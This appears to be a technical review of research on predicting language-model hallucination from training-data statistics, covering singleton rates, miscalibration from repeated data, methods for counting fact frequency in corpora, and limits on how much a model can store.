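The relationship was much weaker when the numbers of copies followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The singleton rate stayed between 70% and 90% as the curve's settings changed, which is expected for a sample of this size. If all 20,000 facts were equally common, about 78% of 5,000 random draws would be of facts drawn only once, and any fairly even distribution gives a similar figure.

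The 2025 version also tested Google's Gemini by putting invented statements in the prompt, without any training. Each statement described a meeting on a numbered day in a made-up city and ended with a random secret message, so Gemini could not have learned it in pretraining. Over 100 rounds, hallucination rose consistently as the singleton rate of the statements went from 10% to 90%. With Gaussian copies, which again gave singleton rates between 70% and 90%, hallucination was unrelated to the rate. The singleton rate therefore predicted differences in hallucination between training sets when their rates were far apart, but predicted them poorly when the rates were 10 or 20 points apart.

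### Why the hallucination rate stayed below the singleton rate

A hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is consistent with the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration and these bigram models were badly calibrated when singletons were common.

If every training fact appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate implies that nearly everything the source produces next will be new. A calibrated model would therefore almost never repeat its training data. But a bigram model repeats its data often, because an item that occurs in only one training fact has only one possible continuation. If half of the model's output repeats training facts, its miscalibration is about 0.5, because the source would hardly ever repeat them. Subtracting this from the singleton rate of 1 leaves a minimum hallucination rate of about 0.5.

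For 5,000 training statements, the allowance for chance in the bound, 7/√n, is about 0.10. In the 80% case, a hallucination rate of 45% is therefore compatible with the bound if miscalibration is at least 0.25. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration was low in models trained on few singletons and higher in those trained on many, as this explanation requires.

Each additional percentage point of singletons raised the hallucination rate by only about 0.56 points. Someone forecasting from the singleton rate alone would have predicted nearly twice as many hallucinations as these models produced.

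### How repeating a few examples reduces hallucination

If miscalibration lowers the minimum hallucination rate, a developer might introduce some deliberately. Miao and Kearns did so by repeating part of the training data, which they call selective upweighting. In the bigram models, they counted some of the training statements twice and recalculated all the probabilities. This left the set of facts in the training data unchanged but made the model overconfident in some of them.

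Suppose a bigram model has learned that Ana and Cruz star in film A and that Ben and Cruz star in film B. After producing "Cruz", the model does not use the first actor to choose the film, so it picks either film with equal probability and is wrong half of the time. Extra copies of the fact about Ana make the model start with Ana more often and also follow "Cruz" with film A more often.

| Extra copies of Ana's fact | False statements | Correct statements about Ana | Correct statements about Ben | Errors when the statement starts with Ben |
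|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 67% |
| 10 | 15% | 84% | 1% | 92% |

The overall hallucination rate falls because the model now generates mostly statements about Ana. It has learned nothing new about Ben, and prompts with his name produce false answers more often than before. Repetition helps by lowering what Das and Srivastava call the innovation rate, the probability that the model produces something absent from its training data.

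Miao and Kearns increased the number of repeated statements in steps of 312, about 6% of the training set. Miscalibration jumped at the first step, stayed high, and returned to its starting level as the repeated portion approached the full set, because counting every statement twice leaves the proportions unchanged. As miscalibration rose, hallucination fell by up to 50%, with the largest reductions in training sets with many singletons.

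These models generate statements freely, so the measured rate depends on which facts appear in their output. In a benchmark, the questions determine which facts are tested. The reduction therefore need not carry over to question answering, and for facts like Ben's it could become an increase.

### Results for transformers

The 2026 version adds experiments on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned them on biographies and repeated about 5% of the training examples. The models are small by present standards, with about 60 million parameters in T5-Small, 350 million in GPT-2 Medium and 770 million in GPT-2 Large.

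Repetition reduced hallucination most in the smallest model, T5-Small, cutting its rate by roughly 40% on a training set with a singleton rate of 27.65%. The GPT-2 models improved much less. Repeating the examples early in training cut their hallucination by 8–10%, but repeating them late raised it. Overconfidence in known facts therefore did not guarantee an improvement.

The paper's introduction reports statistically significant reductions in hallucination in six of eight configurations, but the significance test described in its results is for miscalibration. The test is stronger evidence that repetition worsened the models' calibration than that it reduced their errors.

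Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide and do not recommend calculating a hallucination rate from it, because the coefficients (how much hallucination changes with each point of singletons or miscalibration) vary so much across models and datasets. A forecaster comparing two corpora could still use the bound to expect more hallucination from the one with far more singletons, but would need measurements from a similar model trained on similar data to estimate how much more.

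### A replication, and miscalibration that makes things worse

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) repeated the bigram experiment with invented statements about people, foods and places. They designated 2,000 of 25,000 possible statements as true and trained the model on 200 of those. They added ten copies of each selected fact, whereas Miao and Kearns had added one. Hallucination fell only modestly and sometimes rose again as they repeated more facts.

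This is a weak test of the size of the effect, because chance could strongly affect a result from only 200 statements. A second intervention in the same experiment helps clarify what miscalibration does. It imitated differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can influence a model, usually by adding random noise during training. Ramesh and colleagues added noise to the count of every possible pair of neighbouring items, including pairs that never occurred, and set negative results to zero. A pair with a true count of zero then has an even chance of getting a positive count, so the model starts to produce combinations that were not in its training data. Hallucination rose steadily with the amount of noise.

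Repetition and noise both distort the model's probabilities, but repetition moves probability towards statements in the training data, while noise moves much of it away from them. Knowing only the amount of miscalibration is therefore not enough to predict whether hallucination will fall or rise.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J, a real language model with 6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on more than 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of them too recent to be in its pretraining data. They then had it write articles on the AI topics. The original articles supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with moderate noise added for privacy and 31.6% with more noise. Training with noise also spread the model's probability over more possible next words. But the noise also prevents the model from learning some facts at all,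 which probably explains part of the increase in errors.

### Repetition and the practice of removing duplicates

Developers usually remove duplicate text from a corpus before pretraining because models tend to memorize repeated passages and generalize less well. Miao and Kearns argue that developers should reconsider how aggressively they do this, and suggest putting selected duplicates back, possibly during post-training. The GPT-2 results are a reason to first test when in training to put them back.

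Repetition has drawbacks beyond those in the table of Ana and Ben. It makes a model more likely to reproduce the repeated text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private or under copyright. Overconfidence also makes the model's probabilities less useful as a warning, because high confidence no longer indicates that an answer is likely to be right. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that repetition could also bias a model towards the repeated material and weaken its generalization.

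It is also uncertain how far the result applies to natural text. In the film data, each fact has only one wording, so repeating a fact means repeating its text. Deduplication software mostly looks for matching passages. If two newspapers report the same birthday in their own words, the software keeps both articles, and the model still sees the fact twice.

Adding or removing copies makes the Good–Turing estimate unreliable for a forecaster, because it requires independent samples from the source and an edited corpus no longer consists of them. The earlier corpus of ten statements, with C, D and E as its singletons, had a singleton rate of 3/10. Copying every statement produces a corpus of twenty with no singletons. Removing all duplicates leaves five statements, all singletons. Deleting C, D and E leaves seven statements and no singletons, although a model trained on them knows three fewer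 facts. The source has not changed in any of these cases, so the original 3/10 is still the best estimate of how often it produces something new. The forecaster should therefore count singletons before anyone edits the corpus, and consider separately how the editing will affect the model.

### More singletons and more discoveries

In the Kalai–Vempala framework, a lower singleton rate has no downside, because almost everything a model could say beyond its data is false. Uzunoglu and colleagues dropped that assumption for scientific data and tested whether a higher singleton rate also leads to more correct discoveries.

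The first task was to propose materials. The model received a list of chemical elements, some target properties and the geometry of a crystal with the identities of its atoms removed, and had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy, after the models' pretraining data ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

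In the second task, which was in genomics, the model received a sequence of 200 DNA bases and had to find the single edit that would change the sequence's activity in three cell types by specified amounts. For both tasks, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it on training sets of equal size, with singleton rates from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

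The materials and DNA experiments used a broader definition of a singleton than the film experiments. In the materials data, a singleton was a chemical system (the set of elements in a material) that appeared only once. Water and hydrogen peroxide both belong to the hydrogen-oxygen system, so a training set with both has no singleton for that system, although each formula appears only once. A DNA sequence was a singleton if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other training example. The results therefore concern rare kinds of example as much as facts that appear once.

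Discoveries increased with the singleton rate in both fields and for both models, whether the model had one attempt or sixteen. With sixteen attempts at each material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula in 21.3% of cases at a singleton rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Most of the gain came between singleton rates of 50% and 100%. Removing the crystal geometry from the prompt lowered these figures but left the gain almost unchanged, at 6.7 percentage points instead of 6.5.

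A training set with more singletons also tends to cover more chemical systems, which could explain the improvement by itself. Uzunoglu and colleagues checked this with sets of 10,000 examples that each covered 5,000 systems. They varied only how evenly the examples were spread across the systems, so that between 0% and 40% were singletons. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate.

The scoring counts a formula as an error if it differs from the recorded one, even if it meets every requirement, so the experiment probably undercounts discoveries and overcounts hallucinations.

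### The exchange rate between discoveries and hallucinations

In the theory behind the experiment, some unseen statements are plausible candidates for discovery, and the rest are arbitrary and nearly all false. If the candidates a model produces have an average probability g of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among them is g/(1 − g). When g is 25%, this ratio is one discovery for every three hallucinations.

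Suppose a well-calibrated model has a singleton rate of 40%, so about 40% of its statements are new. If four-fifths of the new statements are candidates with a 25% chance of being true, 8% of the model's output is discoveries and 24% is hallucinations. The remaining new statements, another 8% of the output, are arbitrary and nearly all hallucinations, which brings total hallucinations to about 32%. Halving the singleton rate reduces hallucinations to about 16% of the output and discoveries to 4%.

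In practice, nobody can calculate in advance how much hallucinations will increase as discoveries increase, because the probabilities of the candidates are hard to estimate, as Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge. But when they tested gpt-oss-20b on materials from the same 2024 database copy that it had not seen in training, both discoveries and hallucinations rose with the singleton rate. On materials it had seen, which by definition could not be discoveries, only hallucinations rose.

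For the materials from 2025, hallucinations instead fell as the singleton rate rose. Between 98% and 99% of the model's answers were new at every singleton rate, so that share had little room to grow, but more singletons made a larger share of the new answers correct. These materials differ considerably from the training data, and 72.3% of them belong to chemical systems that the training data do not contain. The singleton rate estimates how much of its source the corpus is missing. When the test questions come from a different source, the rate's effect on hallucination can reverse.

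Repetition has a similar drawback. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times instead of once, calibration worsened most at high singleton rates, and training sets with high singleton rates lost their advantage. Extra passes produced more discoveries when singletons were rare and fewer when they were common. They repeated the whole dataset rather than a chosen 5%, but the result suggests that a developer who uses repetition to suppress new statements may lose correct ones as well as false ones.

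How many discoveries are lost by lowering the singleton rate therefore depends on the type of fact. No pattern makes one unseen birthday much more likely than another, so a developer who covers more birthdays loses almost no discoveries. In materials science, the same change could remove a useful proposal for every few errors it prevents. A developer can set different targets for the two kinds of data, but the singleton rate in one may affect results in the other. When Uzunoglu and colleagues mixed genomics examples into the materials training data, a higher singleton rate in the genomics examples generally increased discoveries of materials, though not at every step.

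## Counting facts in a real training corpus

Facts are easy to count in Miao and Kearns's film data but much harder in ordinary text, where the same fact can be worded in different ways and the same names may appear together for unrelated reasons. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate fact frequency, the number of times a fact appears in the training data. Fact frequencies can help identify which facts a model is likely to lack, whereas the singleton rate describes only the corpus as a whole.

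### One fact, step by step

A forecaster first has to decide what counts as one fact. Researchers usually split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Josh Allen", "plays for" and "Buffalo Bills" (an American football team). The relation matters because the same two names can appear in several facts. For example, the Bills also drafted Allen, which is a separate fact from his playing for them.

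The next step is to collect the possible wordings. A text may call the player "Joshua Patrick Allen", "Allen" or "he", and the team "the Bills", "Buffalo" or "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a Wikipedia article about Allen, in which "Buffalo" means the team in one sentence and the city in another.

The forecaster can then search the corpus. The table applies three kinds of search to eight made-up passages.

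| Passage | States the fact? | Exact sentence | Both full names | "Allen" with "Buffalo" or "Bills" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Josh Allen plays for the Buffalo Bills." | yes | found | found | found |
| 2. A copy of passage 1 on another website | yes | found | found | found |
| 3. "Josh Allen is the Buffalo Bills' quarterback." | yes | – | found | found |
| 4. "Allen is the Bills' quarterback." | yes | – | – | found |
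| 5. "He is the team's quarterback." | yes, in context | – | – | – |
| 6. "The Buffalo Bills drafted Josh Allen." | no | – | found | found |
| 7. "Josh Allen visited a hospital in Buffalo." | no | – | – | found |
| 8. "Ms Allen runs a bakery in Buffalo." | no | – | – | found |

After the forecaster removes the copy, four passages state the fact. The exact search finds only one of them. The search for both full names finds three passages, but one is about the draft. The loosest search finds six, but three are irrelevant and it still misses passage 5.

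To predict what a model will learn, the forecaster should count facts in the version of the corpus the model will train on, because each remaining copy gives the model another chance to learn the fact. The singleton rate, as the previous section explained, should instead be calculated from the corpus as it was before editing. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) describes a typical cleaning process. The researchers looked for near-duplicates using a technique that gives similar documents the same short code, then deleted sentences that matched exactly.

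Finally, the forecaster sorts the facts into frequency bands, since the counts are too rough to distinguish 40 statements from 45. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) used bands of 1–5, 6–20, 21–50 and more than 50 documents. Allen's team has a true count of four, which puts it in the lowest band. The loosest search would move it up one band, and the exact search would make it look like a singleton. Across a whole corpus, exact matching therefore tends to overestimate the singleton rate, and loose matching of names tends to underestimate it.

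### Documents that mention both subject and answer

The standard method comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which counts a document as relevant to a question if it mentions both the question's subject and its answer. If the question is which city Dante was born in, every document that mentions both Dante and Florence counts. The paper uses entity-linking software, which matches each name in a text to an entry in a database, so "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person.

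Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues also found evidence suggesting that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. For a more direct test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents. It changed little on those that had few, because the original model had rarely answered them correctly. Removing the documents shortened training by about 30%,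 which may account for a small part of the drop.

The counts are imprecise. Kandpal and colleagues read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some of it, and 40% contained none. This imprecision matters little when comparing ten documents with 10,000, but it makes it hard to tell whether a corpus states a fact once or never. The researchers discarded every question with a count of zero because the software had probably missed a name, so their results cannot identify the facts that a corpus lacks entirely.

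Accuracy also rises with two simpler counts, the number of documents that mention the subject alone and the number that mention the answer alone. But this is mainly because common names appear together more often. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy.

### Page views, citations and other proxies

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page to estimate how often people write about it, instead of searching the corpus. This takes much less computation than linking names across billions of words, and it works for models whose developers keep the corpus secret. It also requires only the question, so a system could use it to decide when to look something up.

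One study tested models on about 14,000 questions covering 16 types of fact. For almost every type, models were more accurate on popular subjects. But for single questions, the correlation between a subject's popularity and a correct answer was only about 0.1 for a small model and 0.4 for the largest version of GPT-3 tested. Accuracy showed no trend with popularity on questions about which country something is in. Models answered many of these correctly even for obscure subjects, probably because a name often hints at the country.

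Page views measure interest in a subject, not how often texts state a particular fact about it. A singer's page may have millions of views even though hardly any text mentions the singer's birthplace. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) use the number of publications on a topic as a proxy. They acknowledge a similar ambiguity, since more publications can mean more repetition of the same facts or more distinct facts.

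Citation counts are a closer match for questions about who wrote a research paper, because a citation usually names the authors. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers. The error rate was the share of all names in either the model's list or the true list that were not in both. It was above 98% for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. After adjusting for field, year and number of authors, the odds of an error fell by about 35% with each doubling of citations.

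The prompt did not let the models abstain, so they had to guess whenever they did not know. The error rates therefore mostly reflect what the models could recall, not how often they would choose to guess. A model with a very high error rate may still have stored some information about the papers. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct author list from four, it scored 79% on the least cited papers after a correction for lucky guesses. Some of that score may come from clues such as which surnames are common in a field, and the score fell when a wrong list included a real collaborator of the first author.

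Zhong and colleagues also tried counting Google results, which can fail badly for short titles. A search for "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White gave 49.3 million results, although the paper has no citations.

### Searchable indexes and checked matches

Researchers can count an exact phrase in an indexed corpus almost instantly. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All copies of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so a program only has to find the first and last copies to count them all. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed version that needs little memory but takes seconds per query instead of milliseconds.

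Such an index counts only the exact wording. Zhong and colleagues found with paper titles that even a change in capitalization or punctuation can alter the count. A better way to count facts with an index is to search for two names that occur close together. Searching within a shorter span of text returns fewer irrelevant matches but misses more statements that refer back to an earlier name. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) required both names to be in the same sentence, while Kandpal and colleagues accepted any document that contained both.

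Gu and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant matches. For each question, they retrieved the 100 documents whose words best matched it, kept those that contained the answer, and asked the model whether the surrounding text answered the question. A search for the winner of a women's basketball championship, for example, found "South Carolina" in a sentence about a different game. Of 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, 73.9% had the answer somewhere in the retrieved documents, but only 66.2% still did after the model's check. Because the search stops at 100 documents, a fact stated 100 times gets the same count as one stated 10,000 times.

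Gottesman and colleagues instead labelled every person, place and organization in English Wikipedia before any search, using links, entity-linking software and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved using these labels were correct. Searching the text for the standard name was less precise, and precision fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages. Including nicknames in the search and ignoring capital letters reduced precision to as little as 27%.

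The costs differ greatly. In the table, a token is the unit in which a model reads text, either a word or part of a word.

| Count | Example of the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase | 7 bytes of index per token, or about 10 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens | misses other wordings |
| Subject and answer in the same document | three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores for 2.1 terabytes of text | includes documents that do not state the fact |
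| Matches checked by a language model | a 326-gigabyte index for a 171-gigabyte corpus, plus a model check of each match | misses documents that the search does not return |
| Labelled names | five days on eight H100 chips for 3.6 billion tokens | too expensive for most large corpora |
| Page views or citations | one database query per subject or paper | do not measure the corpus itself |

At the same speed, labelling a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take the eight chips more than five years.

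### Results from models with open corpora

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly confirmed the link between frequency and accuracy, using models whose developers released the training data. Gu and colleagues tested nanochat, a family of small models trained entirely on one open corpus of educational web pages. Accuracy more than doubled between the lowest and highest frequency bands, except in the smallest models, which answered almost nothing correctly. The 1.9-billion-parameter version they checked correctly answered about 20% of the Google questions whose answers they had found in the corpus, but only 0.8% of those whose answers they had not found. The 0.8% figure suggests that their search missed few facts that the model knew. A correct answer therefore nearly always requires the fact to be in the corpus, but in a model of this size its presence is usually not enough.

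Gottesman and colleagues found that, for their own models, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views or the number of passages that mention either one alone.

Some types of fact are easier for a model than their frequency suggests. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between frequency and accuracy in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. But the model was 84% accurate at naming the constellation that a star belongs to, even though star and constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. It could probably infer many of the answers from the star's name, as with Alpha Centauri, which is in Centaurus. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that larger countries tend to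 receive more mentions in the OLMo-2 corpus, so a model can often tell which of two countries is larger by picking the more familiar name.

Common names can make a fact harder to learn than its count suggests. Suppose that a company's name appears in 10 million of a corpus's billion paragraphs, and the name of its home city in 100,000. Chance alone would put both names in about 1,000 paragraphs, so finding them together 1,000 times says little about where the company is based. If the company's name appeared in only 100,000 paragraphs, chance would produce just ten such pairs, and 1,000 would be strong evidence of a connection. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* uses mutual information to adjust for this:

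mutual information = P(both) × log [P(both) ÷ (P(subject) × P(answer))],

where each P is the share of paragraphs that contain the name or names. The researchers searched 2.3 billion paragraphs for 12,468 facts and grouped facts with similar scores. In four models, the number of shared paragraphs accounted for 68–75% of the variation in average accuracy between groups, and mutual information for 78–84%.

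### Average rates and single answers

These strong results for groups of questions do not hold for single questions. Suppose half the questions on a test are about rare facts and half are about common ones, and a model answers 25% of the rare questions and 55% of the common ones correctly. A forecaster who knows these rates can predict the overall accuracy of 40% exactly. But if they have to predict each answer separately, their best strategy is to expect an error on every rare question and a correct answer on every common one, which is right 65% of the time. Always expecting an error, regardless of frequency, would be right 60% of the time.

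Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93. For each language, they chose the frequency cutoff that best separated recalled facts from unrecalled ones. In English, the cutoff was 108 documents and classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of English facts, so assuming that it knew all of them would have been almost as accurate. In Catalan, the cutoff classified only 63% correctly. The model recalled 384 facts that fell below it, often because it had learned them from English text.

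For single facts, the mutual information study's predictions of how often a model would answer correctly were typically off by 22 to 24 percentage points, compared with 24 to 26 for predictions from shared paragraphs alone.

Combining corpus counts with the probabilities that a model gives to its own answers might predict hallucination better than counts alone. These probabilities are available only after training, so this method would detect hallucinations rather than forecast them. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested it in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (November 2025), using RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models. They counted how often phrases from each question and answer occurred in the training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens.

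The counts were weak predictors by themselves. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two general-knowledge question-answering datasets, the counts for the questions would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers then trained simple classifiers to detect incorrect answers, using samples where half the answers were incorrect. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for the larger model. Unlike the other tests, CoQA has prompts that include a passage containing the answer.

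| Test | Cutoff on the answer's probability | Best classifier with phrase counts | Same type of classifier with only the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 | 0.781 | 0.773 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 | 0.733 | 0.552 |
| CoQA | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.712 |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are small and may not come entirely from the counts, because the classifiers that used the counts also received the probability of the question's wording. The gain on NQ-Open is larger, but results there varied greatly between repeated runs. Part of that gain came from detecting outputs that contained only the marker that introduces a new question, which are formatting failures rather than plausible false statements.

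Zhang and colleagues also found that 21% of the four-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions, and 44% of the five-token sequences, never occur in the corpus. Some of these are ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him". Failing to find an exact phrase is therefore poor evidence that the corpus lacks a fact.

Inaccurate predictions for single questions do little harm to a forecast of the overall hallucination rate, because errors in both directions partly cancel out. They are a more serious problem for a developer who wants to know exactly which facts to add to a corpus.

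### When the corpus is secret

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, but an outsider can count facts in an open corpus as a substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for trivia questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora, where 1 would mean the questions ranked in exactly the same order. They also estimated counts for GPT-3 by scaling up counts from a smaller open corpus, and found the same relationship with accuracy. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) similarly applies counts from OLMo's open corpus, Dolma, to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, although nobody outside their developers knows how much of Dolma those models saw.

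To turn a rank order into error rates, an outsider could measure the error rate of an existing model from the same developer in each frequency band, then apply those rates to the questions of interest. This assumes that the next model will have a similar corpus, size and training. The estimates will also be less reliable for subjects on which the developer has bought private data, and for events more recent than the open corpus. Proxies can instead be too recent. Zhong and colleagues used citation counts from September 2025, which may include citations that appeared after the models' training data ended.

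The high correlations come from trivia questions, most of which concern facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. Agreement between corpora is probably weaker for the rarest facts. A birthday that appears once in Dolma might appear five times in a larger secret corpus, or not at all if the developer's filters removed the page. An outsider can therefore identify common facts much more reliably than they can estimate a secret corpus's singleton rate.

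## Adding model size and training length to the forecast

Two models trained on the same corpus can learn very different amounts from it, and a small model such as nanochat fails to learn most of the facts in its corpus. To turn a fact's frequency into a probability that the model will recall it, a forecaster also needs the model's size and the number of training passes over the data.

### How much a model can store

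Information theory measures facts in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, two bits settle a choice among four, and so on. A birthday is one of 365 dates, so it takes about 8.5 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this measure to find how many facts a model can store. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and trained models from scratch only on short biographies of them. Because the values are random, a model can't infer them and has to store them, which takes about 47 bits per person. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store roughly 4 million of these people.

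At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the contents of English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. Yet even BLOOM-176B, which is 25 times larger, got most trivia questions about rare facts wrong. Part of the reason is that rare facts have too few exposures, the times a model is trained on a statement of the fact. When each fact had 100 exposures instead of 1,000, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

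Irrelevant text reduced storage much further. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with "junk" data so that seven-eighths of the training tokens taught nothing useful. With 100 exposures per fact, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored less than a junk-free model did with 100. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify an encyclopedia, cut the twentyfold loss to twofold. Much of a real corpus states no lasting facts, so a forecaster should not expect a real model to reach the ceiling of 2 bits.

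A later estimate of the ceiling is higher. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings and calculated how much the trained models helped compress each string. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. This doesn't directly correct the earlier figure, because compressing a random string is a different task from recalling someone's employer. Both estimates imply that storage grows in proportion to model size, and that a model can store only a tiny fraction of a modern corpus. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or 0.05% of the size of that text.

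### What happens when the facts do not fit

A model trained on twice as many facts as it can store may learn far fewer than half of them. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that recall falls below the capacity limit whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold, and that the shortfall is larger when some facts appear more often than others.

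A model can waste capacity by storing partial information about many facts. For example, a model with room for half of the information in a set of birthdays could store half of the birthdays completely and get 50% of them right. If it instead stored half of the information about every birthday, it would narrow each one down to about 19 dates and get only about 5% right.

Ye and colleagues tried removing facts from the training data, using the training loss (the penalty for poor predictions) to select data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. A model with 110 million parameters, trained on a selection from Wikipedia, memorized 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset. So a forecaster can't treat each fact separately, because the same number of exposures may be enough in one corpus and too few in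 another that has more facts for the model to store.

A shortage of storage also affects whether a model guesses. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that forgetting some facts and abstaining on them, which would be harmless, is not the most efficient use of limited memory. In the paper's setting, a program memorizes a list of random true statements, then receives statements one at a time and reports how confident it is that each is on the list. Every statement not on the list counts as false, and false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

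If the program must accept every true statement but may also accept a share ε of the false ones, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. With 2 bits per fact, it will accept at least 25% of false statements, and with 10 bits, at least 0.1%. Under the standard logarithmic penalty, the best strategy for a fixed memory is to give all true statements high confidence, give some false ones exactly the same confidence, and reject the rest. The program then can't tell the accepted falsehoods from the facts. Guo and Li observed the same tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in larger language models fine-tuned on made-up identity numbers and real book numbers.

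Abstaining more often does reduce these errors, at the price of rejecting facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a formula for the trade-off. If memory is R bits per fact and the model accepts a share a of the true statements, then

share of false statements accepted ≥ 2^(−(R + H(a))/a),

where H(a) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability a. With 2 bits per fact, lowering a from 100% to 50% lowers the minimum from 25% to about 1.6%. Xu and colleagues also show that general rules and arbitrary facts compete for the same memory, so a model that spends more of it on rules has less left for birthdays.

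These theorems concern an idealized yes-or-no test, so they don't give an error rate for a chatbot. But they weaken the assumption that a forecaster can estimate how much a model doesn't know separately from how often it guesses, because a model with too little memory can't fully distinguish the facts it lacks from those it has stored.

### Repeated passes over the data

A model's exposures to a fact roughly equal the number of times the fact appears in the corpus multiplied by the number of training passes over the data. Developers commonly make only one pass or a few, so a fact that appears once gets very few exposures.

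Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, measured how extra passes through the training data affect hallucination. They used Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts, such as which tracks are on an album, already split into subject, relation and object. Each entry appears once, which avoids the difficulty of counting how often a fact appears in ordinary text. They trained models with between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters on about 6.5 million or 65 million entries, then gave each model a subject and a relation and had it generate the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the training data did not list it for that subject and relation.

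Larger models and longer training produced fewer errors on a given set of entries, but a larger set produced more errors when model size and the number of passes stayed the same. These errors concerned facts that the models had seen, so the result is consistent with missing mass falling as a corpus grows. In ordinary text, a larger corpus also repeats many facts, and Hron and colleagues suggest that this repetition is why more text normally helps.

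The models needed 20 or more passes over the training data to get close to their lowest error rates. Even then, the largest model with the longest training was wrong about 5% of the time on the smaller set. It had about 250 parameters per entry, enough to store some 500 bits at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. Random sampling explains much of this error. The models chose each next token at random according to its probability, and when the largest model always took the most likely token instead, its error rate fell to about 1.5%. It then also gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a paper.

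No model got its error rate below 50% on entries left out of training, and long training eventually made these errors more frequent. The models could not abstain, so all of these rates measure missing knowledge when a model always guesses.

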